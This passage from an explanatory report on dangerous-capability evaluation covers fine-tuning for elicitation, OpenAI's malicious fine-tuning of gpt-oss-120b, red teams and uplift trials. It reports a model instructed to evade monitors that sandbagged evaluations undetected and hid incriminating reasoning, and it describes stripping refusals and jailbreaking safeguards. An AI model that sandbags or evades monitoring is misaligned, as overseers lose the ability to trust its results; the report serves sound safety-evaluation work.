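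A higher rank can also lower the score. In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with RL on difficult mathematics problems, changing the rank but keeping the learning rate and the rest of the recipe fixed. The model scored 79.3% with a rank-1 adapter, 77.3% with rank 32 and 73.1% with rank 64, but only 4.7% with rank 128 and 2.3% with rank 256. Full fine-tuning scored 77.3% in the same comparison. An evaluator who had tried only rank 256 might have reported that the model could solve almost none of the problems.

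Increasing the batch size didn't stop the large adapters from collapsing. It also hurt the small ones, because each run made a single pass through the data and bigger batches meant fewer training steps. The rank 8 adapter's score fell from 78.1% to 20.3% when the batch size rose from 64 to 256, and the model was still improving when training ended. Thinking Machines Lab had seen no collapse at rank 128 with the same base model, and Kazakov and Javat acknowledge that tuning the training settings for each rank could move the point of collapse. Their model also started without any SFT, so it had to learn how to present its answers as well as how to solve the problems.

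### Elicitation and a well-funded adversary

These experiments suggest that LoRA should usually be enough to bring out an ability a model already has. The evaluator is trying to change the model's behaviour rather than teach it a large body of facts, and a few dozen demonstrations or RL scores contain too little information to exceed the capacity of even a small adapter. In the tests on locked models, training adapters also generally worked about as well as training all the weights.

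An adapter is also a realistic test of what an adversary with little money could do. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) describes a run that used RL with LoRA to substantially improve the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about $9. A small criminal group with public weights and one rented GPU would probably use the same method. If an evaluator's adapter fails to elicit a capability after a thorough search, a group without better demonstrations will probably fail too.

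A government with stolen weights might instead train the whole model on billions of tokens of specialist text. Biderman and colleagues' results on raw text suggest that an adapter would understate what such training could achieve. The same applies to a model that lacks the relevant knowledge because its developer filtered the training data. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on about 300 million tokens, which contain roughly 300 million bits of information if none of the text was repeated. A rank-16 adapter on a model the size of theirs could hold less than a third of that. An evaluator who can't train all the weights should use a high-rank adapter and state that the result doesn't cover an adversary who can train them all.

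Full fine-tuning can damage other abilities, so it is not always the better test. After training on coding questions, Biderman and colleagues' fully fine-tuned model averaged 41.4% on three tests of general knowledge and common sense, while their rank-64 LoRA model averaged 50.9%. The gap was much smaller after training on mathematics. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA caused less of this forgetting even when both methods learned the new task equally well, although it could cause more at high learning rates. A model with an adapter could therefore do better than a fully fine-tuned one on a long task that combines programming with planning and reading.

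In a more detailed test on programming problems, Biderman and colleagues found that full fine-tuning beat the rank-256 adapter when the model had fewer than 64 attempts at each problem, but not when it had more. Models trained with LoRA gave more varied solutions, so they benefited more from extra attempts. If an attacker could try a hundred times, an evaluator who compared the two methods on single attempts would underestimate the adapter.

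### What to vary before reporting a failure

Evaluators should tune the learning rate first. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary LoRA with nine variants meant to improve on it, using supervised fine-tuning. Once the learning rate was tuned for each method, their best results were within one or two percentage points of each other. Fewer than 30% of the 64 earlier studies the paper examined had tuned the learning rate. An evaluator with a limited budget will probably gain more by trying several learning rates with ordinary LoRA than by trying several kinds of adapter at one rate.

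A reasonable starting learning rate for LoRA is ten times the usual rate for full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab has preliminary evidence that fifteen times is better for runs of under about 100 steps, because the matrix *B* starts at zero and takes time to grow. Many elicitation runs will be this short because they use only a handful of demonstrations.

The best learning rate can also depend on the adapter's rank. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026) show in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* that this depends on how the adapter is initialized and how its scaling parameter, α, is set. With the usual initialization and a fixed α, the best rate stays about the same as the rank changes, though going slightly above it can make training fail. Some researchers, including Biderman and colleagues, instead raise α in proportion to the rank. The learning rate should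 then be inversely proportional to the square root of the rank, so going from rank 16 to rank 256 means dividing it by four. An evaluator who changes only the rank may therefore be using a poor learning rate.

The adapter should cover all the layers, or at least the MLP layers. For SFT, it makes sense to raise the rank until the score stops improving. For RL, it is safer to start with a low rank, and if the score drops suddenly at a higher rank, the training recipe may be at fault. Small batches usually work better for LoRA, and Thinking Machines Lab found that raising the rank doesn't make up for the harm from large batches.

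Suppose an evaluator has 24 demonstrations of the security exercises from earlier. Training an adapter for every combination of three ranks, four learning rates and two random starting points would produce 24 adapters, which one server could host together. The evaluator should use the development exercises to choose among them, not the final test. Repeating each run matters more with RL. Across three runs of full fine-tuning with the same settings, Kazakov and Javat's scores had a standard deviation of 7.6 points.

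If all 24 adapters fail, the evaluator can check their performance on their training examples. A model that can't reproduce the demonstrations probably had too low a learning rate or too few training steps, and its failure on new exercises is not informative. If it reproduces them but can't solve anything new, the demonstrations may be too few or too narrow. The evaluator can train on 6, 12 and all 24 demonstrations to see whether the score is still rising, and write more if it is.

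An evaluator with the weights and enough hardware can then check the result with full fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues found that the best learning rate for LoRA is also about right for full fine-tuning if *B* starts with random numbers, *A* starts with zeros, and the multiplier in front of *BA* is 1. The evaluator can therefore search for the learning rate with adapters and do only one full fine-tuning run, which takes less compute than searching with full runs.

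## Case reports of fine-tuning by developers before release

A developer testing its own model has the weights, the training software and usually some expert data, so it can get closer than most outside evaluators to the limit of what fine-tuning could achieve. Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it trained the model to have dangerous capabilities, to see how capable an adversary might make it, and it has published a detailed account of the attempt.

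### What post-training added to GPT-4

Developers routinely do a great deal of fine-tuning during *post-training*, which is all the training that follows the initial stage of learning from large amounts of text. METR (2024) measured how much post-training had improved GPT-4's performance by comparing OpenAI's raw model with the versions released in March and June 2023. The 195 test tasks were moderately easy, such as repairing a faulty server, building a small website and answering difficult questions with the help of a browser. Every version ran in the same simple scaffold, with a command line and Python.

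The raw model solved about 5% of the tasks and the June version about 30%. METR estimates the gain at 26 percentage points, roughly the same as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its most elaborate scaffold. An evaluator who had tested only the raw model would have missed most of the capability that OpenAI's training could elicit.

METR then tried to improve the June version. It added tools for browsing, editing files and organising the model's reasoning. It also collected 8,947 human ratings of individual actions and used them to fine-tune a second copy of the model through OpenAI's hosted service. At each step, the agent proposed eight actions and the second copy chose the best. These changes raised the score from 30% to 38%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

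METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has competently trained it to act as an agent. However, METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, which probably exaggerated the benefit of OpenAI's training. On the other hand, it never used human demonstrations to train the model that proposed the actions, which might have produced a larger gain. Full access to the weights might also have produced a larger gain, because the hosted service offered only SFT and probably adjusted a small set of parameters.

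The figures are also for a model from 2023. Developers have since used RL to train models to reason at length before they answer, and METR's eight points do not include any gain from this kind of training.

### The adversary that OpenAI assumed

Developers of earlier open-weight models often estimated the potential for harm by measuring how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this method falls short because attackers can change the model after downloading it. They therefore used *malicious fine-tuning* (MFT), training gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement, the third category in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, because the model was far from the High threshold there and a little more training was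 unlikely to change that.

OpenAI assumed an adversary with technical expertise, good RL software, the means to collect specialised data, and a seven-figure computing budget in US dollars. This adversary couldn't build a model as good as gpt-oss-120b from scratch but could train the finished model much further. It is far more capable than a small criminal group with one rented GPU.

The adversary's budget would be large even for a developer. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the model's original training run took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 processors, which would cost $4.2 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. The adversary could perhaps pay for this, so the assumption that it can't build its own model must depend largely on a lack of expertise and data and on the cost of failed experiments.

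The adversary OpenAI assumed does not cover some plausible routes to harm. METR, which reviewed the work, gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own purposes and publishes the new weights, which other people then misuse. The start-up might have no bad intentions and more resources than the assumed adversary.

To simulate an adversary, Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b with the same RL software that OpenAI uses for its reasoning models, and ran it at its highest reasoning setting. They first removed its refusals with an extra stage of RL that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly 0%. With mild tuning of the training settings, the model also kept its performance on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Its performance was worth checking because Hossain and colleagues saw damage from some tampering.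 OpenAI had used the same process to make helpful-only versions of other models, including ChatGPT agent.

### The biology run

OpenAI had found in earlier work that web browsing substantially improves models' results on biology tests. The team therefore trained gpt-oss-120b to search the web and read pages while reasoning, rather than just giving it a browser at test time. The training tasks included public and internal sets of biology questions, some of which a novice would lack the expertise to assemble. In early trials the model fell furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so the team added training on this task, using o3, an earlier OpenAI model, to insert errors into existing protocols for gpt-oss-120b to find.

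The team used four main tests. One required long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and another had multiple-choice questions on practical knowledge that few outsiders have. The other two, ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, tested whether the model could find what had gone wrong in an experiment. OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench for this project from 52 protocols that scientists had used themselves and that were not available online. Twelve experts with PhDs also took TroubleshootingBench for comparison.

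The largest gain came on the long written answers. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned one exceeded the expert score of about 20%. The fine-tuned model also did well on practical knowledge. But it scored below the experts on both protocol tests, even after extra training on similar material. Such training would tend to inflate a score, so the shortfall is fairly good evidence of a real weakness.

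Wallace and colleagues credit some of these gains to greater skill in biology, but most to removing refusals and giving the model a browser. An evaluator with a helpful-only model and a good search tool might therefore have got much of the benefit without any specialised biology training. When the team had several copies of the model answer each multiple-choice question and took the most common answer, scores stayed about the same.

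OpenAI compared these results with those of other models as well as experts. The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on practical knowledge and lower on the other three tests, and OpenAI had already placed o3 below the High threshold. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, a Chinese open-weight model, with browsing.

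The researchers also checked whether filtering the training data had an effect. Before the original training of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI had removed some hazardous material and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. o4-mini was trained without that halving but was otherwise about as capable. After the team removed both models' refusals, gpt-oss-120b did as well on biology as its general ability would predict. Wallace and colleagues suggest that an adversary may therefore see little quick gain from training it on more biology text.

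That inference is weak, because halving a dataset still leaves the model plenty to learn from. O'Brien and colleagues filtered much more strictly and found large differences. Wallace and colleagues themselves say that further training on the removed documents could have raised the model's scores.

### The cybersecurity run

For cybersecurity, the team trained the model on 264 *capture-the-flag* challenges, security exercises like those in the earlier example. The challenges came from public competitions and ranged from high-school to university level, though the team hadn't graded some of them. The model worked in a terminal with standard security tools. The team kept the professional-level challenges for the final test and used Cybench, a separate public set, to decide when to stop training.

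The model could also browse the web, where people publish solutions to old competitions. The team had o3 compile a list of sites with solutions and blocked every site on it. The team also blocked any page that contained the hidden string or, in most cases, the name of the challenge. They saw no cheating through the browser.

Training raised the score on professional challenges slightly, but by less than the measurement uncertainty. The score remained below o3's, by three percentage points according to OpenAI.

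The team also tested the models on five *cyber ranges*, emulated networks in which a model must chain several steps together. Without help, every model, including o3, scored 0%. Wallace and colleagues report some success when the models had hints, but according to OpenAI's model card, no model solved any scenario even with hints. This may be because the team tested a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b, while the card covers the released one.

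None of the other elicitation methods the team tried raised the score by more than four percentage points. For SFT, the team collected successful solutions from a precursor of o3 and trained gpt-oss-120b to imitate them. This produced no improvement, even after gpt-oss-120b had reworded the solutions in its own style to make them easier to learn from. The team also had the model propose several actions at each step and pick the best, much as METR had done with GPT-4.

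Repeated attempts helped more, but slowly. To estimate how many an attacker would need, Wallace and colleagues adapted the usual pass@*k* formula for attempts that tend to fail in the same way:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

The attempts are independent if α is 1, but if α is 0.5, a hundred attempts are equivalent to ten independent ones. The researchers fitted *p* and α to their results and projected that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them.

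A well-funded group searching public code for flaws on its own computers may be able to make 367 attempts, but needing that many would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. The projection is also rough, and Wallace and colleagues call their method naive. The model card describes 16 attempts at each challenge, and if the curve was based on a similar number, 367 is far outside the measured range.

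### Why the security training added little

Wallace and colleagues think general weakness as an agent held the model back, rather than a lack of computer security knowledge. It misjudged how long commands would take, misused tools, ignored useful hints, abandoned promising approaches too soon, and sometimes gave up and guessed. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss-120b extensively to act as an agent, so the researchers weren't surprised that training on a few hundred security exercises didn't correct these faults.

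OpenAI's security tests also lacked the sources of improvement seen in biology. The original model never refused a task, so there were no refusals to remove. Even after training, the model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something that helped it make progress only 4% of the time.

But a count of outright refusals may miss what Meta calls "soft refusals" in its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). When Meta tested the released gpt-oss-120b, the model described a strategy for a security challenge but didn't carry it out. Meta thinks this may have contributed to the model's score of 0% on the hardest part of Cybench. OpenAI's anti-refusal training would probably have reduced this behavior, but scores in OpenAI's tests still barely changed, so soft refusals are unlikely to be the main explanation for the small gain.

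The diagnosis is plausible, but it doesn't show that the model had reached its limit. Under METR's elicitation guidelines, guessing with plenty of the budget left would probably count as a spurious failure, and misunderstanding a time limit could well count as another. Handling those runs as the guidelines require could raise the score noticeably. The model kept these habits despite RL on the 264 challenges, but a better scaffold might have corrected them, for example by warning the model before a command ran out of time.

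### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to criticise its method while it could still change it. They saw an early draft of the paper with results from a trial run on o4-mini, and unpublished details of the training data, and they questioned the researchers in a meeting. METR also read transcripts from the o4-mini tests. OpenAI did not ask METR to judge the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights.

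METR made 17 recommendations: seven on elicitation, six on further tests, one on safeguards and three requesting information. OpenAI would consider only proposals it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain, which ruled out work such as commissioning a large new set of expert demonstrations. METR's review therefore covers whether OpenAI did what it reasonably could in about three weeks. A determined adversary might have more time.

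OpenAI counts nine of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted, while METR counts eight, plus one that OpenAI partly addressed. OpenAI carried out five of the seven proposals on elicitation, compared with two of the six for further tests. On METR's advice, it gave the model practice at finding errors in protocols. It also corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated performance and reran all the models on the corrected version.

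METR paid particular attention to ProtocolQA because it was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which o3 had not earlier beaten the experts. A model that also passed ProtocolQA might well have reached High, so an error in this test could have changed the verdict.

The reviewers made 22 recommendations in total, and OpenAI acted on 11. It declined three that the reviewers had marked as urgent. One was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it represents real laboratory problems imperfectly, but OpenAI thought dropping it would leave a major gap. Another was to compare open and closed models in a way that accounts for refusals, which OpenAI expected to be uninformative because closed models rarely refused on most of its tests.

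The suggestion most relevant to elicitation was to use best-of-*N* scaffolding, which picks the best of several proposed answers or actions, in every evaluation. OpenAI had tried this in part of its work and expected little further gain. Its security results support that expectation for this scaffold but don't rule out a larger benefit from a different one.

METR's main complaint was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for rating a model as High, such as which expert scores the model would have to exceed. OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process" that also considers threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again after the paper came out, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

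The model card reports that OpenAI used the 80th-percentile expert score of 36.4% as an indicative threshold on TroubleshootingBench, and that every model scored below it. But people outside the company still can't tell what OpenAI would have concluded if the fine-tuned model had passed that test and failed ProtocolQA, or whether a few more points from better elicitation would have changed the rating. METR would like developers to publish fixed thresholds. As a compromise, it suggests they could update the thresholds from time to time and share each change with the public or outside reviewers before testing begins.

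METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account of the review. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to the contents of a confidential draft. METR says its conclusions did not change.

### How far OpenAI's conclusions reach

After reviewing the tests, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the High threshold in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, even with malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI also concluded that releasing the weights would not significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. The evidence supports the second conclusion better than the first.

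OpenAI didn't fine-tune the rival models or give them all the same tools. This makes the rivals look weaker than they could be, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss-120b adds to what is already available. Treating every model alike would probably have strengthened OpenAI's conclusion that it adds little.

However, that conclusion depended on timing. DeepSeek R1-0528 was at first the main comparison model, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b generally did better. Two more Chinese models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, came out during the work, and OpenAI found them competitive with its fine-tuned model on biology. A few weeks earlier, the same scores would have made the release look like a bigger advance. Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on such comparisons alone. If every developer releases a model only slightly stronger than the last, open models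 could reach High or Critical without any single release appearing to matter much.

The weaknesses in the tests of absolute capability could instead have made the model seem less dangerous than a capable adversary could make it. The training sets were small and left out important skills. The security challenges, for instance, covered cryptography well but had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. The scaffolds were basic, although other researchers have got better results by having one agent track the work and delegate parts of it to others. Some security scores were also uncertain by several points, which could have hidden an error in either direction.

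Assuming a seven-figure computing budget doesn't remove these problems. An adversary could spend less on processors and more on specialists who write training data, and might get better results than OpenAI did. The conclusion is good evidence about an adversary who uses RL, a few public and synthetic datasets and simple tools, but weaker evidence about one who spends a year building the data and scaffold.

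It also applies only to gpt-oss-120b. Wallace and colleagues wrote in the paper that every model they had evaluated was meaningfully below High in cybersecurity. Thirteen months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) placed Astra at Critical. Anthropic believes that its Claude Mythos 5, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" in chemistry and biology.

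Those are closed models, but open ones have improved too. With tools, gpt-oss-120b scored 19% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports 46% for its open model, Inkling, and 54.7% for GLM 5.2, another open model. The tools may have differed, but probably not enough to explain such a large gap.

The small gain from security training may not carry over to these models either. If general weakness as an agent limited gpt-oss-120b, a later model without that weakness might improve a great deal from the same 264 challenges because it could use the specialised practice, or very little because its developer had already taught it most of what they could teach.

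### What developers reported in 2026

Since OpenAI's paper, developers of open models have taken different approaches to fine-tuning before release. In May 2026, Meta published its assessment of Code World Model, an open-weight programming model with 32 billion parameters. Meta tried a range of system prompts and reported the highest score in each area. It also allowed long answers and gave the model ten attempts at each security challenge, with a limit of 15 minutes per attempt. Meta deliberately left out malicious fine-tuning because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models.

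Meta found that the model performed similarly to or worse than three other open models, including gpt-oss-120b. It solved 10 of the 40 Cybench challenges, while the others solved between 7 and 11. None of the four models fully broke into any of ten practice machines, even though Meta told them what kinds of flaw were present and gave them the result of any step they failed.

The assumption about users is hard to defend for a model that anyone can download, because only one expert has to remove the refusals and publish the result. Wallace and colleagues cite several "uncensored" versions of open models already released. Meta acknowledges that a more comprehensive test would include fine-tuning, partly because some models answered security tasks with general advice instead of attempting them. It plans to add fine-tuning in future reports.

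The comparison with other open models still has some value, since an attacker could fine-tune those too. But models with similar scores before fine-tuning won't necessarily have similar scores afterwards. For example, a model that specialises in code might gain more from security training than a general-purpose one.

Thinking Machines Lab went further than Meta in fine-tuning its own models, but not as far as OpenAI. In July 2026 it released Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters that takes text, images and audio. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that the company fine-tuned versions of Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on tasks related to cybersecurity and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company says these versions provided no new uplift and remained comparable to existing open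 models, but it gives no scores for them.

Thinking Machines calls this a study of "worst-case capabilities", but it describes removing refusals without the additional training in biology or security that OpenAI used. That may be a reasonable shortcut in biology, where most of the gain for gpt-oss-120b came from removing refusals and from browsing. In cybersecurity, it would have revealed almost nothing about gpt-oss-120b, which already didn't refuse. If Inkling also attempts most security tasks, making it more compliant doesn't establish what an adversary could train it to do.

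Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release, including FAR.AI on weapons and cybersecurity and Apollo Research on scheming and sabotage. Thinking Machines states in its release announcement, *Inkling* (2026), that the model is not the strongest available, open or closed. The company therefore asked mainly whether the release would add to the risk from existing open models, the kind of comparison that Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on alone.

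For closed models, developers commonly report using helpful-only versions. Anthropic tested several helpful-only snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 during its training, along with safety-trained snapshots. Its July card for Claude Opus 5 describes a test of whether the model could run an online influence campaign by itself. Anthropic found that the helpful-only version fell well short of the necessary capability, while the fully trained model continued to refuse. In September, Anthropic ran the same evaluation on a helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5.1.

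| Model | Date | Weights | How the developer changed the model to test dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Open | RL to remove refusals, then RL on biology or security tasks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | Closed | Helpful-only snapshots taken during training |
| Code World Model (Meta) | May 2026 | Open | No change, only prompts, tools and repeated attempts |
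| Inkling (Thinking Machines) | July 2026 | Open | Fine-tuning to remove refusals |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | July 2026 | Closed | Helpful-only version, in the influence-campaign test |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | September 2026 | Closed | Helpful-only version, in the influence-campaign test |

A helpful-only version is a sensible stand-in for a jailbroken closed model but a worse one for a stolen model. Someone who stole the weights could fine-tune them as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b, starting from a much stronger model. How much that matters depends on the developer's security. For Astra, OpenAI encrypts the saved weights, restricts access to them and monitors every use of the model that involves tools.

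Removing refusals may also leave sandbagging in place, as it did in the auditing game. Anthropic checked for sandbagging in 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests, some of them from a helpful-only snapshot, according to the company's description quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded each transcript for refusals, deliberate mistakes, unhelpfulness or any sign that the tested model had considered these.

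Such a check works only if the model leaves some trace of what it is doing. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on evaluations without being detected. It also included incriminating information in its written reasoning less often than its predecessor did. These results come mostly from tests in which OpenAI had told the model to hide, and they are not evidence that Astra sandbags of its own accord. But a developer with a model like this can't rely on a transcript with no sign of sandbagging to show that a helpful-only version was doing its best.

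## Red-team exercises and human trials

OpenAI's biology tests of gpt-oss-120b compared the model's answers with those of human experts. They didn't measure whether people could achieve more with the model than without it, or whether an inventive user could get better results from it than the test software did. To find out, evaluators have to give the model to people. In a capability red team, skilled people try to get the best performance they can from it. In a human trial, researchers give some participants the model and others only the internet, then compare what the two groups achieve.

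### How a capability red team works

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps the company follows when it brings in outside testers. The company starts with a threat model, a description of who might cause what harm to whom. Its own staff usually choose the first areas to test, because they have seen the early results, and the outside experts then narrow or widen them. In the natural sciences, the team asks where the AI model could change the risk by making work faster, cheaper, more accurate or less dependent on expertise.

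A threat model should also specify how reliable the help has to be. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) points out that causing harm often takes many accurate pieces of information, so one alarming answer may mean little. If a plan depends on ten facts and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, with independent errors, it will get all ten right about 11% of the time. At 95% per fact, that rises to about 60%. A team that collected only the most alarming answers would miss that difference.

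The threat model determines which experts the team needs. OpenAI prioritised the natural sciences, cybersecurity and autonomous behaviour for GPT-4, and looked for people who knew about misinformation and bias for the image generator DALL-E 3. The team also needs people who are good at prompting. Anthropic has them work with the subject experts, and expects this to take more than 100 hours with the model.

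OpenAI then decides which version of the model the team will use, which could be an early version without safety measures, a version with some or all of them, or the released product. For a capability test, a helpful-only model usually works better than the early version because it has had post-training. Ahmad and colleagues warn that a model without post-training is harder to use and generally doesn't show everything it can do, which fits METR's results on the raw GPT-4.

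The interface also affects what a red team can find. API access lets the team automate prompts and build tools around the model. A team with only a chat window can't test what the model would do in a good scaffold. The consumer product shows what ordinary users would encounter, and OpenAI also has a platform that displays several answers side by side.

OpenAI asks its red teamers to record each prompt and response, or the whole conversation, along with the subject, a risk rating on a fixed scale and the reasons for the rating. In a capability test, the failures and the hours spent are also worth recording, because otherwise a success that took ten minutes looks the same as one that took three weeks.

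Finally, OpenAI's staff judge the findings and turn some of them into automated tests. For example, red teamers discovered that GPT-4 could encrypt and decrypt text in variants of Base64, a standard way of encoding data. OpenAI then built tests of whether the model could encrypt or compress a message that another model could read. OpenAI can run such tests on later models without hiring the experts again, but the tests cover only what the experts thought of.

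### Testing the model or its safeguards

Developers also use red teams to attack their safeguards, and these exercises are easy to confuse with those meant to elicit capabilities. The AI Security Institute reports that its biosecurity red-teaming with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks, which work on many different harmful requests. This shows that people can get past the safeguards, but not that the model's answers could help them make a weapon.

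Much of OpenAI's procedure concerns safeguards or the product as a whole. Ahmad and colleagues say thorough capability elicitation may need deeper access than the four versions they describe. Their paper is therefore a better guide to organising a red team than to deciding when elicitation has been thorough enough.

Evaluators can test capabilities on a helpful-only version of the model and safeguards on the product, which keeps the two questions separate. Even then, a successful exercise can leave the risk unclear. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that red teams tend to stop as soon as harmful content appears, so nobody learns whether a user could act on it. Red-team reports also rarely include a baseline showing what the same people could have done with a search engine.

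### Two early exercises in biology

Anthropic's 2023 exercise had no such baseline. Over six months, the company spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts, who learned to converse with its model, jailbreak it and assess its answers. The experts used a secure interface without the monitoring and enforcement tools that Anthropic applied to its public service.

The experts found that the model could sometimes produce accurate, detailed, expert-level knowledge, though not often in most areas. They also saw signs that larger models were more capable. Anthropic concluded that someone trying to misuse biology could work faster with a model without safeguards than with the internet alone. It thought the effect was probably small at the time but might become a real danger within two or three years.

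Because the details were sensitive, Anthropic didn't publish the questions, the scores or how often the model gave expert answers, so outsiders can't check the conclusion or repeat the exercise. The comparison with the internet was also the experts' judgement rather than a measurement. Anthropic named a comparison with a search engine as an important next experiment.

RAND, a research organisation, began a red-team exercise in the summer of 2023. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes 12 teams of three researchers who played attackers planning a biological attack. Each of the four scenarios had one team with only the internet and two that also had a language model. The report calls the models LLM A and LLM B. RAND suggested that each team include a strategist, a biologist and somebody with experience of language models. The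 teams had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the exercise.

Four experts in biology and four in security scored each written plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They gave initial scores, heard the reasons for the lowest and highest, and scored the plan again. RAND combined the two kinds of score into a measure of viability:

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

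Multiplying the scores penalises a plan that is strong in one respect but weak in the other. A plan with scores of 8 and 2 gets a viability of 4, although its average is 5.

| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

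Teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). No plan was good enough to carry out. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the models of that time.

The result is weaker evidence than it sounds because the study had only 12 teams. The published figures imply a 95% interval from about 1.2 points worse with a model to about 0.8 points better, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit. The four teams without a model differed by up to 1.33 points, and Mouton and colleagues think a team's make-up probably mattered much more than access to a model.

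Three extra teams worked on the third scenario to explore this. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third was expert in jailbreaking and scored 5.24, the highest of all 15. However, it started late, and its plan didn't go through the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Its biology score also came mainly from careful reading of the scientific literature, rather than from the model or jailbreaks.

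The exercise also measured the models' capabilities and safeguards together. LLM A refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to the internet. LLM B was more willing to answer, but checking its answers took time, and one team thought it might have slowed them down. Testing a helpful-only version would have shown how much of the disappointing result came from refusals.

Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that policymakers should treat the study as a guide to future research rather than a conclusive result. A year later RAND itself published a very different view in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), which argues from examples that newer models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. The two RAND publications cover different models and use different kinds of evidence.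 Examples can show that a model gives good guidance, but measuring how much further people get with it requires a comparison with people working without it.

Anthropic's later results were also mixed. Its *Strategic warning for AI risk* reports that novices with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its latest model at the time, did somewhat better on weapons-related tasks than novices without a model. But even the best plan from a participant with the model contained mistakes that would have made it fail. The expert red teamers disagreed about how much the model had improved.

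Such verdicts depend on judgement, which is one of the main things people contribute. A training run can raise a model's score on a protocol test without showing whether a plan would work in a real laboratory. People also change the plan. One of RAND's teams did well by working around the hardest part of the biology, a strategy that a test of fixed questions could not have revealed.

### Letting outside teams compete

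A single red team may miss a good approach because its members think alike. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, tried to avoid this by inviting outside teams to compete. They work at Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do in offensive security. An earlier Palisade project had shown how much effort could matter when five weeks of work on the scaffold raised GPT-4o's score on one set of security exercises to 92%, from a previous published best of 40%.

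Petrov and Volkov ran AI tracks at two capture-the-flag contests in March 2025, where agents competed without human help against teams of people. The first lasted 48 hours and had 20 challenges and $7,500 in prizes. Petrov and Volkov set its difficulty so that one of their own agents, React&Plan, would solve about half the challenges. The second was a much larger public competition with 62 challenges.

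| Agent | Solved in first contest (of 20) | Solved in second contest (of 62) |
|---|---|---|
| CAI | 19 | 20 |
| Palisade Claude Code | 19 | 5 |
| FCT | 19 | Did not enter |
| Imperturbable | 19 | Did not enter |
| Cyagent | 18 | Did not enter |
| Project S1ngularity | 14 | Did not enter |
| Palisade React&Plan | 14 | 2 |
| Palisade Aider | Did not enter | 3 |

The best agent came 20th out of 403 registered teams in the first contest and 859th out of 8,129 in the second. These ranks overstate how well it did, because many registered teams never solved anything. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the agent was in the top 13% and the top 21%, respectively.

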